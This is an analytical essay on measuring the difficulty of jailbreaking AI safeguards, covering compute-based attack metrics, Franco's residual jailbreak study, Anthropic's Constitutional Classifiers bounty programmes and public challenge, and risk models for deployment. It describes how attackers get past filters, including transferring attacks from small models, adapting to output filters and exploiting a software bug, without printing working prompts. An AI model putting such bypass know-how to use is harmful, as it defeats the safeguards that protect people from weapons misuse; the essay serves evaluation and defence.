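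The red-teamers attacked the model's own refusals rather than a separate filter, although a filter could also reason before it decides. Counting attempts gives a hasty rewording the same weight as an hour of careful thought, and leaves out preparation that the developer never sees, such as practice on another model.

The count also depends on how success is defined. Zaremba and colleagues also ran an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts per request. On one set of harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts however much inference compute the model used. They attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's policies, since the attacker often rewrote a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules, and the grader still counted the answer as a success. In such cases, a low number of attempts may reflect the grader's criteria more than the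 model's robustness.

### Counting computation

One automated attempt can also take far more computation than another. A program may submit a request in a ready-made wrapper, or test more than a hundred variants on its own copy of the model before choosing one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort in floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. It adds up the operations of the target model, any model that writes the attacks and the model that judges the answers. It then plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded as a function of the average computation used so far.

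One summary figure is the average computation used per trial by the point where an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. An attacker who wants a 50% chance of success on a single request has to be ready to use more than this, because the average includes trials that succeeded early and stopped.

One study compared three automated attacks on small open models, allowing up to ten steps per request. Against a base model without safety training, all three reached a 100% attack success rate. But the attack that needed the most computation to reach 50% used 6.4 times as much as the one that needed the least.

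The ranking of two models can also depend on the attacker's computation budget, so a success rate measured at a single budget can favour either model. Under one attack, the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B resisted better than the safety-trained version when the attacker had little computation, but worse when the attacker had more.

Larger models were harder to attack, but how much harder depended on the attack. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed by 20 for the most compute-intensive attack and by only 2.8 for the least intensive, which still succeeded on 94% of requests. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from repeatedly running a target model about 15 times as large. An attacker with a private copy of the model has to supply that computation, while a customer who sends requests to a company's model pays whatever the company charges.

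The absolute figures should be treated with caution. The paper's formula and averages imply that its judge needs about 32 trillion operations to assess one answer, but the paper reports a total of only 8.2 trillion for the least computationally demanding attack to reach the halfway point on the smallest model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks designed around a particular defence. Such attacks would probably have made the models look weaker.

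Attackers can also do most of the computation on a smaller model. In the same study, attacks prepared on a model with 0.5 billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion. Further computation on the small model soon stopped helping, and the success rate stayed well below half. But 15% may be enough for an attacker who doesn't need a specific request to succeed.

Defenders can also use more computation, for larger models, more adversarial training or longer reasoning. Howe and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, note that many attacks succeed more often with more computation. They conclude that little can be inferred from a test with fixed computation on a handful of model sizes, because a change on either side could drastically alter the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues quote Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models without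 special defence training were modestly more robust on most tasks, though not reliably. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, the same line of work found that additional computation improved attacks significantly and predictably.

The long-run advantage depends on how quickly *D* grows with defence computation. If *D* grows with the square root of defence computation, the defender needs four times as much computation to double *D*, while an attacker only has to double the budget to restore the old chance of success. If *D* grew with the square of defence computation, the defender would have the advantage. The test on o1-preview can't settle which is closer to the truth, because its results list levels of inference compute rather than amounts. Longer reasoning also requires extra computation on every request, including harmless ones, whereas training requires it once per model.

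### High resistance and cheap successes

A model can resist the great majority of attacks and still take little effort to attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and, in a later round, Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, wrote the white paper alone and used the lab's own attack software. An attacker model with its safety training removed tried to get harmful answers to 7,826 requests and had access only to the text that the target returned. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted those that at least four judges rated harmful.

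The strongest attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1, so all three models resisted it on more than 91% of requests. (The paper's conclusion gives 89% for Opus 4.8, which doesn't match its results.) But the attack still succeeded about once in every 11 to 20 requests, with no human expert involved. Franco doesn't give a price per success, so the claim that successes were cheap rests on the small number of steps and the absence of human labour.

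About half of the successes against each of the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds of refinement. If every request had the same constant chance of success, each round would have contributed about a third. The requests probably differed a great deal in difficulty, with the easy ones succeeding in the first round and the rest taking longer or failing. For example, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded on 46% of requests about psychological manipulation. An attacker who would accept any of the 7,826 answers needs only a dozen or two requests on average, but one who needs a particular answer may never get it.

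Part of Fable 5's resistance came from returning no text, which it did in 44% of the attempts that Franco used to compare the three models. Among the attempts that did get an answer, the strongest attack succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and at 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Not answering does protect against misuse, but the study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones would also go unanswered.

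The rates also depend on the judges. On the two attacks that all three models faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 5.8% when four of five judges had to agree, and would have been 1.4% if all five had to. People checked only small samples of the verdicts.

### Measuring the whole pipeline

Franco did not model the output filters and monitoring of a finished product, and expected them to reduce real-world success further. Separate tests of the model and the filter aren't enough to calculate the size of this reduction. Suppose 10% of attacks get a harmful answer from the model and 10% get past the filter. If the two events are independent, 1% of attacks do both. The figure is 10% if the same attacks succeed against both, and zero if no attack does.

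Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that an attack should count as a success only if the request passes any input filter and the answer is harmful and passes any output filter. In a small experiment, an automated attack on Mistral-7B, an older open model, succeeded on 97.6% of requests without a filter and on 28.4% with OpenAI's moderation filter around the model. But the attack had no information about the filter and stopped as soon as it had a harmful answer, whether or not the filter would block it. When the researchers changed the attack to continue until an answer was both harmful and accepted by the filter, it succeeded on 88.3%.

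The original attack took an average of 2.03 rounds per request, or about 2.1 per success without a filter if the 97.6% success rate comes from the same runs. The adapted attack took 3.42 rounds per request, or about 3.9 per success. The filter had at first seemed to stop most attacks, but it didn't quite double the effort for an attacker who adapted to it. Xin and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and a better filter or a more cautious model might do much better. Still, the pattern isn't unusual. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported rates close to zero.

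### Why figures in human hours go out of date

Suppose people need 1,000 hours per success against some filter, which costs $50,000 at $50 an hour. Then somebody writes a program that needs 200,000 attempts per success, at one cent each. A success now costs $2,000, and takes ten minutes if each attempt takes three seconds and a thousand run at once. The filter hasn't changed, and people working by hand would still need 1,000 hours, but that number no longer describes the attack a developer should worry about.

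Copies of one program tend to produce the same ideas, so running a thousand of them is not quite like hiring a thousand people. A person may still be needed to think of a new kind of attack, and hours are a sensible unit for that work. A program can then try thousands of variations on the idea, and the effort required for each success depends on attempts and computation. The developer can limit attempts, for instance by closing accounts after repeated blocked requests, but nobody can limit the computation that attackers use on their own machines.

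Automated attackers improve too, so figures given in attempts or operations also need a date and a description of the attacker. Between his two rounds of tests, Franco replaced his attacker model because it was no longer the strongest available. The higher success rates against Fable 5.1 may therefore be partly due to the new attacker. Franco had not retested Fable 5 with the new attacker, which would have separated the effect of changing the attacker from the effect of changing the target.

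## Large red-teaming tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for models that it sells, unlike the injury filter, which never protected a product. It has paid people to attack several versions of them. Participants spent thousands of hours and sent well over a million queries, but they rarely succeeded, partly because success required much more than getting one harmful text accepted.

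### Scoring a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues had in mind an attacker with no scientific training who wants a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon. This person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a single leaked fact would help little. The researchers therefore count a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably and gets highly detailed answers to the vast majority of questions.

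Sharma and colleagues judged whether an answer was detailed enough by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. They put each question to that model several times and had a language model turn the answers into a rubric, a list of details that a full answer should contain. A grading model then gave the answer under test one point for each detail it found. The answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For example, if the rubric listed 12 details and the unguarded model averaged 10 points, an answer needed at least five points.

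In the paper's test, a universal jailbreak had to reach this mark on all ten questions. This standard is far stricter than the injury filter's, under which a single sentence mentioning a bruise counted as a success. A strategy with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten only 11% of the time.

The hardest question matters most under this rule. Only four reports reached the half mark on the most resistant of the ten questions, compared with over 30 on the easiest, so at most four could have been universal. A different set of questions could have changed the result even with the same filter. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious actor would need answered.

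Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps.

Whether he is right depends on how much an attacker can do with incomplete help. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of a project with many steps, all of which must work. A step works 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% of the time with half the detail. From their most successful participant's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, which gives an average chance of 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. (The paper reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.)

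This model assumes the attacker can't retry a failed step. If the attacker can notice each failure and repeat the step until it works, with the same chance of success each time, the filter only raises the average number of tries needed for 50 steps from 53 to 65. The paper acknowledges that people could recover from some errors and calls the model illustrative. Partial jailbreaks matter more when recovery is easier, so Willison's objection seems reasonable for any project where mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

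### The paid test

Sharma and colleagues ran their test through HackerOne, a company that organises payments to outsiders who find security flaws. About 800 people applied and the team invited 405. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The team offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid out $95,000 in total.

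Participants had help that a real attacker would lack. They received a description of the system, and for most of the programme they learned which of their answers had reached the half mark and could then submit once more. This help probably made the filter look easier to beat than it would be in use.

The prototype filter was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate the paper calls impractically high. The result therefore shows that a very strict filter can resist this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that one with a tolerable refusal rate could.

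Participants submitted 113 reports. The team set aside 28 because they were not applicable, concerned the wrong subject or had been replaced by a later submission. No report gave at least half as much detail as an unguarded model on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. When the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

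Some partial successes were also less harmful than their scores suggest. The rubric gives points for details in an answer, whether or not they add up to usable instructions. One answer scored 8 out of 12, against 10 for an unguarded model's answer, but the team judged it less useful for the harmful task. They concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

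Another result gives some support to that conclusion, which is a convenient one for a developer. The team ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model without any safety training, and only about 16% produced an answer that met the half mark. The researchers think this is because participants had changed what the questions meant to get past the filter. The rate was 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with a classifier on the prompts, and 0.5% with classifiers on both prompts and answers. Most of the attempts would therefore have failed even without a filter, so a raw count of attempts is also a poor measure of how much serious attacking took place.

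### Estimating hours from usage logs

The Redwood contractors clocked in and out, but Anthropic's participants worked at home whenever they liked, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their working time. They divided time into intervals of equal length *d*, counted those in which a participant sent at least one query, and multiplied the count by *d*.

The choice of *d* makes a large difference. Someone who sends queries at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31 is counted as working for 10 minutes if *d* is five minutes, but for an hour if *d* is 30 minutes. The team therefore surveyed participants during the programme and chose the *d* that brought the total from the logs closest to the hours that 69 of them reported. It paid $50 per survey response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the number of hours.

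This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours for the whole programme, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract says "over 3,000 hours", which is consistent with the lower end of that interval.

To check the interval, the team repeatedly split the 69 people into groups of 45 and 24, fitted *d* on the larger group and predicted the smaller group's hours. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were much too narrow. To contain the reported total 90% of the time, the interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, which is nominally a 99.9% interval.

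The check can't detect errors in what people reported. If all 69 had overstated their time by a quarter, the true total would be nearer 3,800 hours, and the logs would still appear to match the survey. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may have inflated the estimate. Leaving out queries sent faster than a person could plausibly type changed the estimate by less than 150 hours, so automated queries were less of a problem.

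Participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours. The zero-success bound therefore gives a minimum of just under 1,600 hours for the mean effort to find one, or about 1,100 if the true total was at the lower end of its interval. Both bounds apply only to the prototype that refused 44% of traffic and to people like those who took part.

### A success that the classifier had detected

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The team found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. They attributed the success to this mistake and did not count it.

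It is reasonable to leave out the success caused by the bug when measuring the classifier alone. But participants were attacking the whole system, which had one success against it in 4,720 hours, and a malicious user would not have cared which component had failed. Cunningham and colleagues later listed infrastructure reliability among the lessons of the work because such bugs can act as effective jailbreaks.

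Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the biology classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Attack difficulty metrics don't apply to traffic that the classifiers never screen.

### A week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants faced eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. In the accompanying chart, 339 is the number of people who passed the first question, so the count may leave out those who didn't pass it.

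Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants (one of them a team) passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four strategies universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and change the approach for some others. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their strategies did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

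Passing all the levels therefore took about 925 hours per success, based on only four successes, with a 95% interval of about 360 to 3,400 hours. A universal jailbreak took about 3,700 hours, based on only one success, with a 95% interval of about 660 to 146,000 hours. This is consistent with the earlier test, which found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours. If they took 3,700 hours on average, a test of that length would still find none about 28% of the time. The two tests also used different questions and different versions of the classifiers.

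The timing of the four successes is more informative, because they all came in the last two of the seven days. If people had worked equally hard every day and successes had come at a constant rate, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants may have needed several days to learn how the filter reacted and to work through the levels. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably increased effort after that. A test stopped after five days would have reported no successes in perhaps 2,500 hours, and the zero-success formula would have given a reassuring bound shortly before the first success.

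Anthropic said the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a product it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers. The grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question, though Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

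### Breaches per query

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compared four systems. The first, which they call last-generation, has separate classifiers for prompts and answers, like those of 2025. The second has a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. The third is the two-stage filter described earlier. The fourth replaces the filter's first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

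Since the systems received different amounts of testing, the paper mainly compares them by serious breaches per thousand queries. A serious breach again means getting half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. The table converts these rates to queries per breach and adds 95% intervals, calculated from the counts assuming that breaches occur independently.

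| System | Queries | Serious breaches | Queries per breach | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The difference between the first two systems could easily have arisen by chance, though the paper treats it as evidence that exchange classifiers are substantially more robust. Their rates differ by a factor of 2.1 (2.2 in the introduction). If the true rates were equal, each of the 15 breaches would have a 226/921 chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and two or fewer would do so about 25% of the time.

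The evidence for the final system's advantage is no stronger. By the same calculation, a split as uneven as 13 to 1 between the last-generation and final systems would occur about 15% of the time if their true rates were equal. The corresponding probability for the two-stage and final systems is 51%.

Pooling the three newer systems, which all judge answers in the context of their prompts, gives slightly stronger evidence. Together they had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the last generation, they would account for 8 or fewer of the 21 total breaches only about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that judging answers in context helps, but the grouping was chosen after seeing the data. The evidence would be weaker if one skilled participant accounted for several of the last generation's 13 breaches.

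The tests also changed between the systems. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, and stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. The rubrics should have made attackers more efficient. Removing the deduction may have led participants to send more queries per idea, which would reduce the number of breaches per query even if the filter had not improved. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

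The researchers counted only queries from participants whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. This is sensible, but it could also exclude a careful attacker who did most of the preparation elsewhere and seldom triggered the classifiers.

### How long the breaches took

Participants also reported how long they spent developing each attack. Four strategies against the last-generation system scored at least half marks on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one strategy did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

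That looks like a large improvement, but it compares one observation with four. If attackers succeed at a constant rate, so that discovery times are exponentially distributed, there is about a 7% chance that a single discovery time would be at least 3.7 times the average of four others, even if the filters were equally difficult. The figures also measure time to discovery rather than effort per success.

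The only serious breach of the final system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that this was the highest minimum discovery time of any system, but a minimum depends heavily on the number of breaches. If discovery times are exponentially distributed with mean *D*, the shortest of *n* times averages *D*/*n*, so the fastest of 13 discoveries would be expected to take a thirteenth as long as a single discovery against the same filter. The researchers warn that measures other than breaches per query depend more on the amount of testing.

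For the final system, total effort is a better starting point. The team estimated it at 1,736 hours from the logs, this time using five-minute intervals. There was one serious breach, so the effort per success was 1,736 hours, nearly 60 times the 30 hours that the successful participant reported.

### No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours

Nobody in the final test got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The zero-success bound therefore puts the mean effort for such an attack at 580 hours or more. If the true mean were 580 hours, at least one of a hundred attackers working 40 hours each would almost certainly succeed.

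The final test was also too short to show that the final system is better in this respect than the last-generation one. Testers found four such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system and none in 198,000 to the final one. If all queries to both systems had been equally likely to produce one, all four would still have come from the last-generation system about 37% of the time.

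Anthropic reports in its summary that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak of the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as a strategy that consistently works on "a majority of target queries". The one serious breach seems to meet that definition, since it worked on at least six of eight queries at half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic's claim holds if a universal jailbreak has to answer every question.

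The two-stage filter shows that such a result may not hold in general. In an earlier version of the paper's abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented this filter as the production-grade system. They said it had demonstrated protection against universal jailbreaks because no one had obtained fully detailed answers to all eight questions in more than 560,000 queries. The later version still reports that result but adds the footnote about the outside experts who broke the same filter.

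The two are consistent. Applied to those queries, the zero-success bound implies that participants needed at least 190,000 queries on average for a universal jailbreak with full detail. The bound does not apply to the experts, who were different people with different tools. The same caution applies to the 580 hours for the final system, since the abstract of the paper on that system describes its result in almost the same words.

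According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks trying to bypass a biology classifier. They found a high-severity bypass for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then announced Anvil, an automated red-teamer built on Claude, which found more severe bypasses than people had in 23 of 24 biology comparisons and matched them in the other.

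Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, from October 2026, describes what appears to be the same system and says that it finished within 48 hours. These are news reports of a company's claims about its own tool. If the claims are accurate, 430 hours of human work made these classifiers look much more resistant to the best available attacker than they were.

### What the payments reward

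Payouts in the first test totalled $95,000 (including nearly $3,000 for surveys), or about $20 per estimated hour. The rewards were very unequal, though, since most active participants can't have earned much. A bounty programme therefore measures how much work people will do for an uncertain payment.

This problem grows as a filter improves. The top prize in the final test was $35,000. If a universal jailbreak took 580 hours on average, a persistent participant could expect to earn about $60 an hour from that prize. At 5,800 hours, the rate would fall to about $6. People who estimate their chances well would leave, so a growing share of the remaining hours would come from people who don't. A malicious attacker may have reasons to continue that are unrelated to hourly pay.

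The rules also influence which attacks people look for. In the 2025 test, an answer earned its full reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic raised the reward for universal attacks, lowered it for those that answered fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. These changes should give a better estimate of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find. They may also have discouraged people from pursuing or submitting partial ones, in which case a lower count of serious breaches would partly reflect the new rewards.

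### Answers that the attack makes worse

An attack that gets past a classifier can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, to test two attacks that the previous-generation classifiers had failed to stop. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

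Since each question has four options, guessing would score 25%. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the milder attack and only about 15% under the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would be unwise to rely on those obtained with the second attack. Counting both attacks as equal successes would therefore understate how hard it is to get useful help, but the large gap between them suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

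The rubric partly accounts for this, because a confused answer will usually contain fewer of the expected details. But its standard is based on the unguarded version of the same model, so it rises as models improve. A degraded answer from a very capable model might score below half and still be more useful than an older model's best answer. Hours per universal jailbreak could then stay the same, or increase, while the help available to an attacker improved.

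### Refusals and computing costs

The prototype's 44% refusal rate was far too high for a product, so Sharma and colleagues built a second version with classifiers for chemical weapons. On an automated set of jailbreak attempts, this version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. The 4,720 hours of human attacks tested only the prototype, so they do not show how hard the second version is to beat.

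A filter with a low average refusal rate can still be very annoying for people in some professions. In a sample of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself, and the second version's classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are closer to what a working chemist might ask.

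These classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%. The estimate uses Anthropic's prices per token and the average length of a sample of conversations, rather than measured computing time. The input classifier processes everything the user sends, and the prompts in the sample averaged about 19,000 tokens, compared with 600 for the answers.

The 2026 paper gives costs for all four of its systems:

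| System | Computing cost of the filter, relative to the last generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system saves a lot of computation, and this saving is much better established than the gain in robustness. The probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes to the separate classifier. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

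Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as a reduction of 87%, but the first figure came from a small sample and an older system. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the previous generation, the reduction is about a third. All three newer systems refused less traffic than that version and had fewer breaches per query, so stricter filtering can't explain whatever improvement there was. The final system refused somewhat more than the two-stage one, which makes the difference between their breach rates even harder to attribute to a better classifier.

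## From a difficulty figure to a decision to deploy

A developer may know that attackers need 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and still not know whether to release the model. That depends on how many people will try, how long they will keep trying and how skilled they are. It also depends on whether they share the jailbreaks they find, how soon the developer notices and fixes them, and how much harm a single one makes possible.

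### A hundred attackers

As before, 100 people each spend 40 hours attacking a filter, or 4,000 hours in total. The table assumes that successes occur at a constant rate. It shows the average number of people who succeed, and the probability that at least one does, as the mean effort *D* rises.

| *D* | Average number who succeed alone | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3.9 | 98% |
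| 2,000 hours | 2.0 | 86% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.04 | 4% |

If attackers keep their methods to themselves, doubling *D* from 1,000 to 2,000 hours halves the average number of people with a working bypass, from about four to about two. If whoever succeeds first publishes the method, all 100 attackers can use it, and the same doubling only lowers the average from 98 to 86. With sharing, the developer would need a *D* of 100,000 hours to bring the average down to about four.

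Sharing also makes the most skilled attacker more important than the typical one. Suppose *D* is 50 hours for one expert among the hundred and 100,000 hours for each of the other 99. The 99 together have a 4% chance of at least one success, while the expert alone has a 55% chance. Attackers' time budgets can also differ widely. Ten people working full time for a year would spend about 20,000 hours, five times as many as the hundred attackers together.

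### How long a bypass stays open

A published bypass works only until the developer fixes it. Suppose the attackers spread their 4,000 hours evenly over a year, or about 11 hours a day, and publish everything they find. With *D* at 1,000 hours, a new bypass appears about every three months. If the developer takes *τ* days to notice and fix each one, and the remaining weaknesses stay as hard to find as before, the share of the year in which at least one bypass works is

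1 − exp(−*hτ*/*D*),

where *h* is the number of hours of attack per day.

| Time to notice and fix | *D* = 1,000 hours | *D* = 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 15% |
| 7 days | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 1 day | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Halving the time to a fix has the same effect as doubling *D*. It may also be much easier, since adversarial training of the injury filter needed thousands of new examples to double attack times once.

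A secret bypass is a harder problem, because the developer may learn of it only when somebody else finds the same weakness and reports it. Suppose a filter has one weakness at a time, and attackers search for it for *m* hours a day and testers for *n* hours. The developer fixes it as soon as a tester finds it, and another weakness takes its place. In this simple model, the attackers have a working bypass for a share *m*/(*m* + *n*) of the time, whatever *D* is, because a higher *D* delays attackers and testers equally.

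If attackers spend 5 hours a day searching for bypasses and honest testers spend 45, the attackers have a bypass 10% of the time. At a *D* of 1,000 hours, each secret bypass lasts 22 days on average, and at 10,000 hours it lasts 222 days. Bypasses become rarer as the filter improves, but each one lasts longer, which suits an attacker who needs months of help. The developer can reduce this risk by paying for more testing or by monitoring the model's use to detect bypasses.

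### Projects with many steps

A working bypass does harm only if it helps somebody finish a harmful project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each step succeeds independently, 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. With classifiers, each step has a 60% chance of getting full detail and a 40% chance of getting half, so the chance of finishing *N* steps is (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)ᴺ, or 0.77ᴺ. For 50 steps, that is about 2 in a million.

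Nearly all of the reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that 60% of attackers have a bypass that gives full detail on every step, and the other 40% have one that gives half the detail. The average chance of success on a single step is still 77%, but the chance of finishing all N steps is now 0.6 × 0.95ᴺ + 0.4 × 0.5ᴺ.

| Steps | No classifiers | Classifiers, independent steps | Classifiers, same detail on every step |
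|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 36% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 4.6% |

For 50 steps, the classifiers reduce the chance of finishing by a factor of about 36,000 in the first case and only 1.7 in the second. A universal jailbreak is by definition close to the second case, because the same strategy works on most questions.

The results of Anthropic's week-long public contest fall somewhere in between. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four winning teams needed several individual jailbreaks to pass the eight levels. Even a good strategy needed adjusting. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that contestants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth.

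If every new question took three hours, 50 questions would take 150 hours. That would deter many people, but the time grows in proportion to the number of questions, whereas in the independent model the chance of finishing shrinks exponentially. However, three hours was the minimum, and the contestants could learn from a grader when an answer was good enough.

A small group with a universal jailbreak can also account for most of the average chance of finishing. Suppose 1 attacker in 100 has a universal jailbreak that preserves full detail, and the other 99 face independent steps. The average chance of finishing is then about 0.08%, so the classifiers have reduced it by a factor of 100 rather than 36,000. The average therefore depends much more on how many attackers can get a universal jailbreak than on how the classifiers perform on a typical step.

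### Turning hours into expected harm

In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, proposes five steps for judging safeguards. The developer first specifies the attacker and the kind of harm, then describes the safeguards, tests them, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and finally argues that they are sufficient.

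Such an argument is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, in which case attack difficulty hardly matters. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that the safeguards prevent misuse.

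*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument of the second sort for an imaginary developer. The paper is by researchers at Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, and AISI presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as part of its work on more rigorous evaluations. It sets a threshold *T* for the expected harm that the assistant adds, measured, for example, in deaths per year. The attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

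In this procedure, red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many of the requests each person has gotten answered after each hour of work, giving partial credit for answers less detailed than an unguarded model's. This produces a curve for each red-teamer instead of a single average, and the curve can show whether someone who has beaten the filter once can beat it again with little extra work.

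Banning accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. Experts then adjust the difficulty figure for illegal methods that testers can't use but criminals can.

The next step converts time into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *L* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to persist, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The annual risk is

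*R* = *aL* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Clymer and colleagues calculate this for a world with the guarded assistant and a world without any assistant, and attribute the difference to the assistant. (As printed, their formula for the world without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, which must be a slip.)

The red-team results enter through *p*(*t*). Suppose a novice makes *Q* harmful requests per day with an unguarded assistant, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

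*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

The safeguards make answers take longer to get, so some people give up. They don't reduce the chance that a given number of answers leads to success.

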